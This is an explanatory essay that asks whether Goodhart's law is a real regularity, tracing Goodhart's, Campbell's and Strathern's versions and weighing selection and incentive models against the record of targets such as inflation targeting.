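# Is Goodhart's Law a Regularity? The Skeptical Case and the Record of Successful and Failed Targets

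## What did Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern claim?

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistic stops being a reliable guide once people use it to control or reward something. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made a remark to that effect about the money supply in 1975. The best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *Improving ratings*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, proposed a similar law in the 1970s. People now cite Goodhart's law about school tests, hospital waiting times, police statistics and the training of AI systems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suspect that such wide use has made the term ambiguous. Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern made different claims, on different evidence, and whether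 "the law" is a dependable regularity depends a good deal on whose version is meant.

Suppose a parent's goal is for a child to become a better reader. Reading ability is hard to see directly, so the parent counts the books the child finishes each month. The count is a measure, and it is also a proxy because it stands in for something unobserved. If the parent then pays the child a pound per book, the count becomes a target, which is a measure with rewards, penalties or control decisions attached. The child may read more, but may also choose the thinnest books or report books they never opened. Those last two responses are gaming, which means raising the measure without serving the goal.

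### A remark about money

When Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, he was the only person there who knew the latest monetary theory well. Britain had devalued the pound the year before and needed loans from the International Monetary Fund. The IMF's terms depended on a demand-for-money function, an equation estimated from past data that predicts how much money people and firms will want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. Officials agreed a forecast for output, prices and trade, then used the resulting national income in the equation to calculate how much money the country would need. They set a ceiling on domestic credit after allowing for money expected from abroad, and the borrower had to stay under that ceiling to draw the next part of its loan.

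This kind of control relies on the equation M × V = P × Y, where M is the stock of money, V is its velocity (the ratio of national income to the money stock), P is the price level and Y is real output. The equation is true by definition, but it is useful for control only if V is predictable. In that case, an authority that steers M also steers P × Y, and inflation with it. Money is an intermediate target, a quantity the authorities control because they believe it affects their goal. Low inflation is a final target, which they want more or less for itself.

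Much therefore depended on whether the demand for money was stable, and the Bank asked Goodhart to find out. His 1970 estimates, made with Andrew Crockett, showed a fairly stable relation both for narrow money (M1) and for £M3, a broader measure that includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used the result as one argument for dropping the direct limits on bank lending that had been in force almost continuously since 1939. If demand was stable and responded to interest rates, the Bank could control money growth through interest rates alone. The limits were dropped in 1971. Over the next two years, lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalled that "his" function broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it.

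Demand-for-money equations also went wrong across most of the developed world between 1972 and 1974, almost always worst for the aggregate that the central bank preferred. Goodhart used this observation in a paper on Britain's experience at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. He later reprinted the paper as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. His law was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

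Goodhart has never claimed much for the line. In his 1997 memoir he called it a "jocular footnote" and found it slightly odd that his public reputation should rest on it. Half a century after the conference, Goodhart (2025) described it in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, as a humorous throwaway with no deeper analysis behind it, "just some limited empirical observation". He added that other people had turned it into a serious component of the social sciences.

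Goodhart himself listed other things that could have upset the equations in those years: the oil shock, the sharp rise in inflation, the boom and bust in property, and large swings in interest rates. He replied that these might explain some loss of fit, but he was struck that the equations for the chosen aggregates suffered most. In Britain, M1 went through the same shocks as £M3, yet its equation held up. The oil shock also came late in 1973, when £M3 had already been behaving abnormally for a year or more.

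Goodhart explained the British case mainly by the 1971 reform. Once free of lending limits, banks competed hard for large deposits by offering market rates. At times some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing a bank loan straight back, which raised £M3 without adding to spending. M1 largely excludes such deposits. The policy change therefore probably did break the relation, and officials had made that change partly because they trusted the relation. This fits what Goodhart described, but it differs from the modern picture of people gaming a target, because the banks and their customers were seeking profit and had no £M3 figure to hit.

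Hardly any published monetary targets existed before 1975. Hotson's *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010) dates the first to West Germany in late 1974, followed by the United States, Switzerland and Canada in 1975 and Britain in 1976. Oliver's *The long road to 1981* finds that until 1974 the British authorities seemed to care little about monetary control of any kind. The IMF's credit ceilings are a partial exception, but most of the breakdowns behind the 1975 remark came before the formal targets that later writers blame for them. Goodhart's own accounts differ on this point. In 1997 he wrote of each central bank's "preferred monetary indicator", and in 2025 of its monetary target.

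Part of the pattern could also be a statistical artefact. Suppose a central bank compares several aggregates and picks the one with the best past fit to national income. Each measured fit is r = q + e, where q is the lasting strength of the relation and e is luck in the sample. Picking the highest r tends to pick a high e. Luck does not carry over, so the chosen aggregate should fit less well afterwards even if nobody acts on the choice. With five aggregates of equal q, and independent, normally distributed luck, the chosen aggregate's e averages about 1.16 standard deviations above zero, and its fit should fall by that much. The other four had slightly bad luck on average, so their fit should improve a little. An economist who watched only the changes would therefore see the chosen aggregate deteriorate most.

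How far lucky selection explains the failures of the 1970s depends on how central banks chose their target aggregates. Goodhart wrote in his 2025 entry that each country, including Britain, tended to choose the aggregate with the most stable record. In 1997, however, he wrote that the Bank of England preferred £M3 largely because it could break down £M3's movements by source of credit. If the 1997 account is right, lucky selection explains little of the British failure, though it may explain more elsewhere. Selection alone can make the chosen aggregate's apparent advantage over its rivals disappear, but it cannot make that aggregate fit worse than they do.

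The relation that collapsed was £M3's predictable link with current incomes and interest rates. But £M3's surge in 1972–73 and its later slowdown both came before the same movements in inflation, so nearly all British monetarists became more convinced that broad money was the aggregate to watch. One cycle proves little about broad money, but a statistic can fail in one use and do well in another over the same few years, which the word "collapse" rather hides.

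In later evidence on monetary targets, the effect of the target is also hard to separate from that of other events. In a preliminary study, *Uncovering the Goodhart's Law*, Takeda and Ueda (2005) compared the velocity of money in Japan with the values that interest rates would predict. They found large departures in the early 1970s, the late 1970s and around 1990. They thought the 1970s departures might be due to changes in monetary control, including the Bank of Japan's decision in 1975 to emphasise the money supply as an intermediate target. The studies they cite differ on the cause of the departure around 1990, which could be financial deregulation, the bubble in asset prices or a shift in policy. Economists had been quoting Goodhart's law for thirty years but had seldom tested it. When Takeda and Ueda searched the main economics database in October 2005, the most recent paper with the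 law in its title dated from 1985.

Economists had concentrated on a related idea with a proper theory behind it, the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people choose how to behave partly in light of the policy they expect, so an equation estimated under one policy will shift when the policy changes. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a past tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. If a government tries to lower unemployment by raising inflation, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the trade-off disappears. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, calls Goodhart's version the more pessimistic of the two, because Lucas's lets economists model how people will respond and rely on the relations that still hold. Goodhart regards his law as somewhat more general, since the authorities also react to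 a target. Once they have announced one, they have a motive to show success and may look away when they notice someone manipulating the figures.

### Campbell's laws of corruption

Campbell wrote about evaluating social programmes, and he wanted more evaluation. He gave a version of his paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's Sydney paper. The fuller text appeared in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), and scholars usually cite the journal article (Campbell, 1979). Near the end of the paper, he offers two "pessimistic laws (at least for the U.S. scene)". The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the social process it was supposed to monitor.

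People usually treat the corruption of a measure and the corruption of the process it measures as one law, but one can occur without the other. Campbell's police example includes both. Some American forces judged themselves by clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes they solved. Officers could raise the rate, and so corrupt the measure, by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also corrupt justice by striking bargains with burglars. A man caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of old burglaries, including some that the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed he had never committed.

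The damage in Soviet factories was mostly of the second kind. Factories made heavy nails when planners set output targets by weight and small ones when they set them by number. The reported weights and counts could be accurate while the country ran short of the nails it needed. In Vietnam, American commanders introduced the "body count" as a more careful replacement for inflated estimates of enemy dead, then began rating units by it. Campbell thought the resulting pressure contributed to the massacre at My Lai. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test.

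Campbell said he took this evidence seriously "although it is predominantly anecdotal". Nearly all of it concerns indicators that went wrong, so it cannot show how often indicators go wrong. His one attempt at a comparison sets voting in Chicago against the census there. The vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought this was because votes had always carried jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anybody had used census figures for political decisions. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two cases, and elections differ from censuses in many other ways.

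Campbell names the US cost-of-living index as a statistic that had already become a regular part of political decisions, yet a few pages later he lists it among those that "seem relatively immune to distortion". On a strict reading of "the more use, the more corruption", that should not happen. His law allows for it because he wrote only of pressures and of what an indicator is apt to do, and pressures can be resisted. He concluded that researchers should study how the resistant indicators are run and copy those methods. An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana teaching, and in a later experiment of the same kind the Seattle teachers' union acted as watchdog. Campbell wanted to build in such checks from the start. He also assumed that using several imperfect indicators together would help, though he noted that an earlier writer on performance measures had doubted it.

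Campbell still supported quantitative evaluation. In the same paper, he argued for much greater use of random assignment, so that evaluators could compare people who received a programme with similar people who did not. Where officials insisted on giving places to the neediest, he recommended ranking applicants by a score and comparing those just above and just below the cut-off. In *Reforms as experiments* (Campbell, 1969), he had complained that vague evidence suits administrators because it leaves them in control of what the public hears about their programmes. He advised using these methods to evaluate policies but not the people running them, partly on moral grounds and partly because people whose careers are at stake will sabotage the data.

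### How the remark became a slogan

The sentence now known as Goodhart's law comes from writing about audit and accountability. In a 1996 essay on the history of accountability, Keith Hoskin gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern took it up the following year in a paper on British universities, whose teaching, research and administration were coming under growing national scrutiny. She credited Hoskin with making the link to Goodhart.

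Strathern's example is milder than the famous sentence just before it, which is absolute. Like Campbell's law, the example describes a matter of degree. It concerns the 2.1, the upper second-class degree that many British employers look for. Strathern observed that the more a 2.1 becomes the expected result, the less it distinguishes one student from another. This can happen without cheating. If teaching improves and nearly every student earns a 2.1 fairly, the grade becomes less useful for ranking students, although it may still accurately show that they have reached a standard.

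Readers remembered the famous sentence, and McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge applied mathematician, credited Strathern with a restatement more succinct and more general than the original. Other versions differed more from the original. Alison Wolf, in a talk on educational assessment, gave the law as "Any measure used for control becomes unreliable" and attributed it to Goodhart. A glossary entry for researchers, FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, credits him with observing that measurement inherently changes behaviour, a claim that doesn't require a target. Goodhart himself made the law stronger when he restated it in 1997, dropping the words "tend to" and writing that the regularity "will collapse".

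### Which claim is the law?

Goodhart's 1975 remark is about a relation between two quantities. A central bank could count £M3 without error and the figure could still stop predicting incomes. Steele illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales may well predict births a year or so later, but if a government restricted them to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings. The sales figures would stay accurate, and no one would have gamed anything. Campbell was concerned with people who have reasons to distort a number, or to distort their work to suit it, which is closer to what most users of the slogan have in mind. In *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, a short 2026 note on usage in the technology industry, alexwlchan quotes a colleague's view that people who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell.

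The claims also differ in what would refute them. Strathern's sentence, read literally, covers every measure that becomes a target, so a single target that remained a good measure would refute it. Campbell's laws are compatible with any number of sound indicators, provided that heavier use brings more pressure and, other things equal, more distortion. Testing them means comparing indicators that carry different stakes, or following one indicator as its stakes rise. Goodhart's claim is the hardest to test because he said only that a regularity "will tend to" collapse, not how often, how soon or how completely. Someone who defends Strathern's sentence with Campbell's police examples, then answers a successful target by citing Goodhart's "tend to", has switched between three claims of different strength.

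## What counts as a target failing, and does theory say it must?

A target can fail in two ways. The measure can track the goal less accurately than it did before it became a target. Or the target can harm the goal, leaving it worse served than it would have been without the target. Strathern's sentence covers only the loss of accuracy, but people often quote it as if it covered both. For example, they learn that some hospitals manipulated their waiting-time figures and conclude that the target didn't help patients.

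### Accuracy and harm

Suppose a health ministry starts to reward hospitals for treating patients on time. Before the target, hospitals report that they treat 80% of patients on time, and an audit finds the same figure. A year later they report 95%, but a second audit finds that the true figure is 92%. Of the 15-point rise, 12 points are real and 3 points, or a fifth, are gaming. The measure has become less accurate, because it was right before and is now 3 points too high. The goal was still served, since late treatment fell from 20% to 8%.

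The 12 points are a change over time, though, and whether the target did harm depends on what would have happened without it. If the ministry had also hired more doctors, and on-time treatment would have reached 85% without the target, the target added only 7 points. If it would have reached 94%, the target did harm even though the figures rose. If the ministry's real goal is patients' health, it also needs to know whether staff rushed treatments or neglected patients whom the target did not cover.

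Loss of accuracy and harm can occur together, separately or not at all:

| | Goal better served than without the target | Goal worse served than without the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure as accurate as before** | Hospitals add staff, treat more patients on time and report honestly. | Every hospital moves the same number of nurses off the wards to meet the target. Ward patients lose more than punctual patients gain, but the reports are honest and still rank the hospitals correctly. |
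| **Measure less accurate** | Hospitals report 95% when the truth is 92%, up from 80%. | Hospitals meet the target by relabelling late patients, and the relabelling takes up staff time that used to go on treatment. |

A figure can also be accurate enough for one use but not for another. If every hospital inflates its figure by exactly 3 points, the national total is wrong but the hospitals' ranking in a league table doesn't change. The average error is the same if half the hospitals inflate by 6 points and the rest don't inflate at all, but the ranking then depends partly on which hospitals inflated their figures.

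In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008), the economists Courty and Marschke test for loss of accuracy by comparing the association between a measure and the true goal before and after an organisation introduces the measure. If the association weakens, they count the measure as distorted, and they found evidence of this in a public-sector organisation. But the association can also weaken because a target works. Suppose hospitals' true on-time rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, and random error in the reports has a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between report and truth is then 0.89. If the target raises the lowest rates until the true rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation drops to 0.55, although nobody has gamed anything. Strathern's example of the 2.1 degree works in the same way.

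Testing for harm requires different evidence. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke studied a large government organisation whose staff timed or shaped their reports to win larger awards. They asked whether this gaming affected only the accounting or also took resources away from productive work, and found that it had a negative effect on the organisation's true goal. The incentive as a whole may still have done good, if it also drew out extra work worth more than the harm from gaming.

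### Picking the highest scorers

An imperfect measure doesn't have to lead to either kind of failure, and a very simple model is enough to show it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true value of the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between measure and goal. Somebody has a large set of options, such as grant proposals, can see only M, and keeps the options with the highest M. Nobody games the scores and the options themselves don't change, so anything that goes wrong comes from selection alone.

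In the simplest case, the goal G and the discrepancy ξ are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of an option's score, so an option that scores m has an expected goal of m/2. An option that scores 2 has an expected goal of 1, and an option that scores 4 has an expected goal of 2. High scores overstate the goal on average, but the expected goal still rises with the score. If the discrepancy has variance v, the expected goal is m/(1 + v), so with a noisier measure the expected goal rises more slowly but still rises.

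The table shows what happens as the selector becomes stricter.

| Options kept | Average goal, selecting on M | Average goal, if G were visible | Correlation of M and G among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 2.67 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 3.37 | 0.25 |

The correlation falls because the surviving options all have similar scores, so the differences between them are mostly luck. Judged by correlation, the measure gets worse at every step, but each step also improves the average goal, and the selector gets about 71% of the gain that perfect information would bring. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak version of Goodhart's law because the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly.

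The happy result depends on how rare very large errors are or, in statistical terms, on the tail of the discrepancy. Suppose the true worth of 10,000 grant proposals is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Each score equals the proposal's true worth, except that a clerical error has added 100 points to 100 proposals at random. Keeping the top half by score gives an average worth of about 7.5, and keeping the top tenth raises it to 9.1. But the top hundredth consists entirely of proposals with the clerical error, so their average worth is 5, the same as choosing at random.

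A power-law discrepancy, in which huge errors are uncommon but never vanishingly rare, does the same thing more gradually. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with such a discrepancy and a goal spread evenly over a fixed range, stricter selection first raises the average goal and then lowers it sharply, back to where it would have been with no selection. They attribute this to how far options overshoot the threshold. A poor option needs a bigger error than a good one to pass. With normal errors, an option that needs a big error usually passes only narrowly. With a power law, the expected overshoot grows in proportion to the error needed, so among the options that pass, the worst tend to score highest. With a threshold of 10 and a power-law exponent of 3.5, an option whose goal is 1 scores 16 on average if it passes, and an option whose goal is 0 scores 16.7.

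Even here, if the discrepancy is independent of the goal, selection gives an expected goal at least as high as random choice would, whatever the shape of the tails. A good option needs less luck than a bad one to clear any threshold, so it is at least as likely to be selected. Excessive selection can lose gains that milder selection had secured, but it can push the expected goal below the average for the full set only if bad options tend to have bigger errors.

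Selecting harder on a measure can also make it more reliable. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws and the discrepancy has the thinner tail, the correlation between measure and goal among top scorers approaches 1 as selection tightens. If the discrepancy has a much thicker tail, the correlation turns negative, but in the case El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the damage starts only when the selector keeps about one option in four million. They also suggest a rough rule that a correlation of 0.9 makes it risky to keep fewer than about the top half. That rule can't hold in general, because in the normal-distribution case above the correlation starts at 0.71 and keeping only the top one in a thousand is still beneficial.

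### No, benign, weak and strong

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. They sort outcomes by what happens as the score threshold rises towards its limit:

| Case | Correlation of measure and goal above the threshold | Expected goal above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
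| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Approaches its minimum |

The two papers use different notation. Majka and El-Mhamdi raise a threshold m where the 2024 paper shrinks the share of options kept, which is equivalent. They introduce the model once as G = M + ξ, but their results use M = G + ξ, as here. The difference in labels matters more. In the 2024 paper, "weak" meant that the correlation had fallen to about zero and "strong" that it had turned negative. The normal case was therefore weak in 2024 but is benign in 2025. The case of an evenly spread goal with power-law errors was strong in 2024 but is weak in 2025, because the goal falls back to its average, not to its minimum.

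The "weak" case includes very different outcomes. If the errors follow an exponential distribution and average 1% of the goal's range, the expected goal levels off at about 99% of the best possible value. That counts as weak, and so does a target that ends up no better than a lottery. To decide whether a target harmed the goal, we would have to compare the outcome with having no target, which none of the four definitions does.

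Majka and El-Mhamdi give a clear example of harm, in which the errors depend on the goal and the worst options get the largest errors. In one version, the measure has a correlation of about 0.65 with the goal across all options, so it would look usable if checked in advance. Roughly one option in a million scores above 100, and the average goal value among those is about one millionth, compared with 1 for options picked at random. A thinner tail makes the goal collapse faster in this set-up, so it isn't safe to say in general that heavy tails are the danger.

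Gaming can create a link of this kind where none existed. For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that each extra point of score predicts (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) extra points of goal, where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the discrepancy and c is the covariance between them. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives ½. Now suppose that hospitals are given a target, and those with the poorest true performance inflate their figures the most because they have the most to hide. If that moves b to 4 and c to −1.5, the formula gives −¼, so a higher score predicts a worse hospital. The reversal in this example does not require heavy tails, but it does depend on hospitals responding to the target.

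El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built a toy recommender system whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes drift towards what they have been shown. Across 100,000 possible settings, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The setting with the best measured score produced a satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting would have produced 56,539. They say this is not compelling evidence that the law holds in practice, and the result depends on one carefully chosen mistake. But it shows that even when a measure correlates well with the goal across all options, the option that scores best can be far worse than the best one available.

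### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four variants by cause. The first, the regressional, is the same effect as the m/2 result. Anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, so top scorers disappoint. They say this cannot be avoided, which is right for an inexact measure whose errors are unrelated to the goal. But the effect is mild, because the selector should still take the highest scorer and only has to expect less than the score indicates.

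Whether regressional cases count as examples of Goodhart's law is disputed. A commentator in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objected that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about them, and that any natural definition wide enough to include them is very broad. The objection has some force. Counting regressional cases leaves Goodhart's law with hardly any exceptions, but the resulting law is compatible with a target that works well.

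The extremal variant arises when selection reaches values at which the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, if an instrument reads too low in winds above its design limit, a formula fitted in ordinary weather will give wrong estimates of storm damage. The relation may be different at those values, or people may have fitted too simple a formula to a narrow range of data. In either case, a target that stays within the familiar range avoids the problem.

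In the causal variant, somebody acts on the system and the action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A planner who uses wind-speed records to site a great many windmills will slow the wind. A teacher who drills pupils in general exam technique changes one of the reasons two tests agreed, so their scores will probably agree less afterwards, though the pupils need not be worse off. In machine learning, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a system which learns without accounting for causal structure can end up with a proxy misaligned with the goal. They distinguish three structures in which this happens, the most familiar being a hidden common cause.

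The adversarial variant requires other people with aims of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law in this category, along with the story, which they call "supposed", that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

The regressional effect is close to certain but mild, while the extremal, causal and adversarial effects can do serious damage if certain conditions hold. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim accepted that the regressional effect is unavoidable in unconstrained optimisation, but thought that regressional and extremal mistakes should both be avoidable in practice. Manheim and Garrabrant say that how much these effects matter also depends on how much optimising power is applied to the proxy. A computer search may be able to select one option in a million, which a ministry with 200 hospitals can't do.

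### When people respond to the stakes

In the selection model, the errors exist before anyone selects, but a target gives people a reason to add more. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can raise their action. As the stakes rise, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

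In the leading example of Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information*, a person with natural action η and gaming ability γ chooses an action x. Their payoff is s times the observer's estimate of η, minus (x − η)²/γ for departing from the natural action. If the observer raises the estimate by β for each extra unit of x, the person does best by choosing x = η + sβγ/2. When everyone has the same γ, they all inflate x by the same amount and the observer can subtract it. But when γ varies, the inflation becomes noise multiplied by the stakes s.

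For example, hospital A might have η = 6 and γ = 1, and hospital B η = 5 and γ = 3. If sβ is 0.5, A scores 6.25 and B scores 5.75, which is the right order. If sβ is 2, A scores 7 and B scores 8, which reverses the order. Observers who expect gaming will trust the score less, which lowers β and restrains the gaming somewhat, but Frankel and Kartik find that higher stakes still leave less information overall. This is about as close as theory comes to deriving Campbell's law. The result concerns accuracy. The extra effort in the model burdens the people making it, but Frankel and Kartik don't claim that the observer's wider goals suffer.

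Since β matters as well as s, making a measure harder to game can increase gaming. Gans and Kominers show in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* that this can happen when scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms. If a metric is heavily gamed, making it somewhat less gameable can increase the market's trust in it faster than it reduces the metric's exposure to gaming. When scores only rank people for a fixed number of places, making the metric less gameable never increases gaming.

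### Paying for part of a job

In economic models, a target usually harms the goal because people neglect work the target doesn't measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for both responses, and they use it to work out how strong the reward should be.

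Let B₁ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills, which the test measures, and B₂ the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. Let k be the amount of effort on higher-order thinking that a teacher gives up for each extra unit spent on basic skills. If the teacher is indifferent to risk, the best bonus rate is

B₁ − k × B₂

With B₁ and B₂ both equal to 10, the best bonus rate is 10 if the tasks do not compete. It falls to 6 if each unit of effort on basic skills displaces 0.4 units of the other kind of effort, and to zero if it displaces a full unit. If it displaces more than that, the school should, in principle, penalise high scores. If teaching the basics makes the rest easier, k is negative and the best rate rises above 10. If teachers dislike risk, errors in the test scores shrink the bonus further.

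Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best in one kind of case. They consider a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured, but whose courtesy and attention to detail can't. They assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and that the contractor can move attention freely between the two. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the contractor's attention to it, and the customer gets nothing of value. A fixed wage avoids this because, in the model, people are content to do a certain amount of work unprompted and will divide it as asked. The result follows from those assumptions, but they are severe, since few workers abandon the rest of the job entirely because one part of it carries a bonus. In a related comparison of employees with independent contractors, Holmstrom and Milgrom note that under a more flexible cost function an employee's best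 commission need not be zero, though it stays below an independent contractor's.

They wanted to explain why explicit incentives are much rarer inside firms than earlier theory predicted. Fast-food chains are one of their examples. A franchisee who pays a royalty of at most 10% keeps at least 90% of any extra sales, while the manager of an otherwise similar company-owned restaurant typically has no explicit bonus on sales or profit. In their account, the franchisee also bears the loss if the restaurant runs down, so a strong reward for current sales is safe. A manager with the same reward could neglect the building at the company's expense. Managers without a bonus still have some incentive, since their bosses' opinion of them affects promotion and future pay.

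A measure can also mislead by rewarding worthless activity. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that when pay depends on something other than the employer's objective, the contract will not in general produce the best achievable incentives, even if the employee is indifferent to risk. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a similar two-activity model that is simple enough to work through by hand.

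Suppose real work and gaming each raise the measure by one point per unit, but real work is worth one pound per unit to the employer and gaming is worth nothing. Each activity costs the worker half the square of the amount done. If the bonus is b pounds per point, the worker does b units of each. The real work is worth b and the two activities together cost b², so the net gain is b − b². This is zero with no bonus, peaks at 25p when the bonus is 50p, returns to zero at a bonus of one pound, and is negative above that. If the measure picked up only real work, the best bonus would be one pound and the net gain would be 50p. So a moderate target still beats no target, even though half of the measured improvement is fake at every bonus rate.

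In general, Gibbons's formula for the best rate is (|f|/|g|) cos θ. Here f lists how much each activity adds to the employer's objective, g lists how much each adds to the measure, and θ is the angle between the two lists when drawn as arrows. The best rate is zero only if the arrows are at right angles. Any rate more than double the best one is worse than a rate of zero, if the worker's wasted effort is counted as a loss. The employer's output itself would fall only if gaming reduced the time for real work, which Gibbons's version rules out for simplicity and Holmstrom and Milgrom's allows.

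On this account, a good target induces valuable actions, and correlation with the goal is a poor guide to whether a measure will do so. Gibbons, who credits the point to later work by Baker, gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price. The two may be highly correlated because the business cycle moves both, but a manager paid on earnings will still neglect the long term. Conversely, a very noisy measure can be a decent target if the only way to raise it is to do the job.

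Two car-repair examples in Gibbons's paper show how much alignment matters. When a firm that fitted windscreens switched from salaries to pay per windscreen, output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted and kept faster workers. Windscreen fitters have few ways to raise the count except to fit more windscreens. Sears paid its mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics used their greater knowledge of what a car needs to mislead customers into unnecessary repairs. Sears dropped the scheme in 1992.

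### How strong a law does theory support?

In theory, Strathern's sentence is false as a universal statement. Some measures become more reliable as people select on them, and many that become less reliable still help improve the goal. The claim that needs the fewest assumptions is that high scores on an imperfect measure overstate what has been achieved. There is also good theoretical support for the claim that measures lose accuracy as the stakes rise, where people differ in their ability to game them. An imperfect measure harms the goal only if its errors are large and concentrated among bad options, or if incentives are strong enough to pull effort away from valuable unmeasured work.

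The models therefore support "use weaker incentives than you would with a perfect measure" much better than they support "don't use targets". They also fit the looser claim that proxies create a pressure towards failure, but that pressure may be too small to matter. Its size depends on things the equations leave open, such as how much effort a bonus displaces and how easily people can fake the result. Estimating those requires studying targets that governments and firms have set.

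## Is inflation targeting a counterexample?

Central banks lost faith in money-supply targets during the 1980s, but most later adopted an inflation target. Borio (2024) calls inflation targeting the de facto global monetary standard. Dan Davies points out in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that Goodhart was one of the international advisers on the drafting of New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began inflation targeting, so he can hardly have objected to targets as such.

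A price index could stay accurate while inflation ran out of control, and inflation could stay low for reasons unrelated to the target. It therefore takes separate evidence to show that the index is accurate, that inflation is under control, and that the target is the reason.

### How an inflation target works

The 1989 Act left the inflation target to a Policy Targets Agreement, which the governor of the Reserve Bank had to negotiate with the government. The first agreement, signed in March 1990, defined price stability as annual inflation of 0 to 2%. The bank then decided how to meet the target, and the governor was accountable for the result. Mervyn King, who ran the Bank of England from 2003 to 2013, describes in *Inflation targets* (King, 2025) how the idea spread to other countries. Canada adopted a target in 1991, when its inflation was above 6%. Britain followed in 1992 and Sweden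 in 1993, after both had failed to hold a fixed exchange rate. By 2005, 22 countries had inflation targets, and by some counts more than 50 do now.

The central bank's main tool is the short-term interest rate. When the bank raises it, borrowing costs more, people spend less, and firms find it harder to raise their prices. This takes time, so the bank sets the rate based on the inflation it expects in 18 months to two years. It raises the rate if the forecast is above target and cuts it if the forecast is below. It doesn't try to offset the effect of every oil price jump on inflation at once, because that could require a deep recession.

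Unlike a money-supply target, an inflation target doesn't depend on any one economic relationship, since the central bank can use whatever information it likes and revise its view of how the economy works. King thinks inflation targeting succeeded because it came with new institutions, an arrangement he calls "constrained discretion". Officials were free to use their judgement but had to publish their reasoning and defend it. The Bank of England began publishing an Inflation Report in 1993, and after 1997 each member of its rate-setting committee cast a vote that was made public and answered to Parliament for it.

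### Why the figure is hard to game

A hospital that reports its own waiting times can alter the figures, but a central bank doesn't compile the price index it targets. In the euro area, for example, the European Central Bank sets interest rates and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes the inflation figures. The bank can move the index only by changing the prices people pay, which is its job.

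Governments have more ways to influence the inflation figure. In October 2026, South Korean inflation was 2.8%. Hong Ji-hee (2026) reported for the news site iNews24 that world oil prices had risen, but a government price cap kept fuel inflation roughly where it had been the month before. The index was still accurate because it recorded what drivers paid. But a cap can postpone a price rise or shift the cost to refiners and taxpayers, which a consumer price index does not show. Governments may also cap fuel prices for reasons unrelated to an inflation target.

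Central banks have more freedom over the target than over the index, and the European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve both define their own targets. The Fed's rate-setting committee agreed on a goal of 2% in 1996 without fully settling which of two price indices it meant, and kept the goal private until 2012. In 2020, the Fed decided to aim for 2% on average, so that inflation above 2% could make up for earlier shortfalls, and in 2025 it dropped the averaging. A bank that can redefine its target may be able to make a miss look smaller, but the Fed made the 2020 and 2025 changes publicly and kept the 2% figure.

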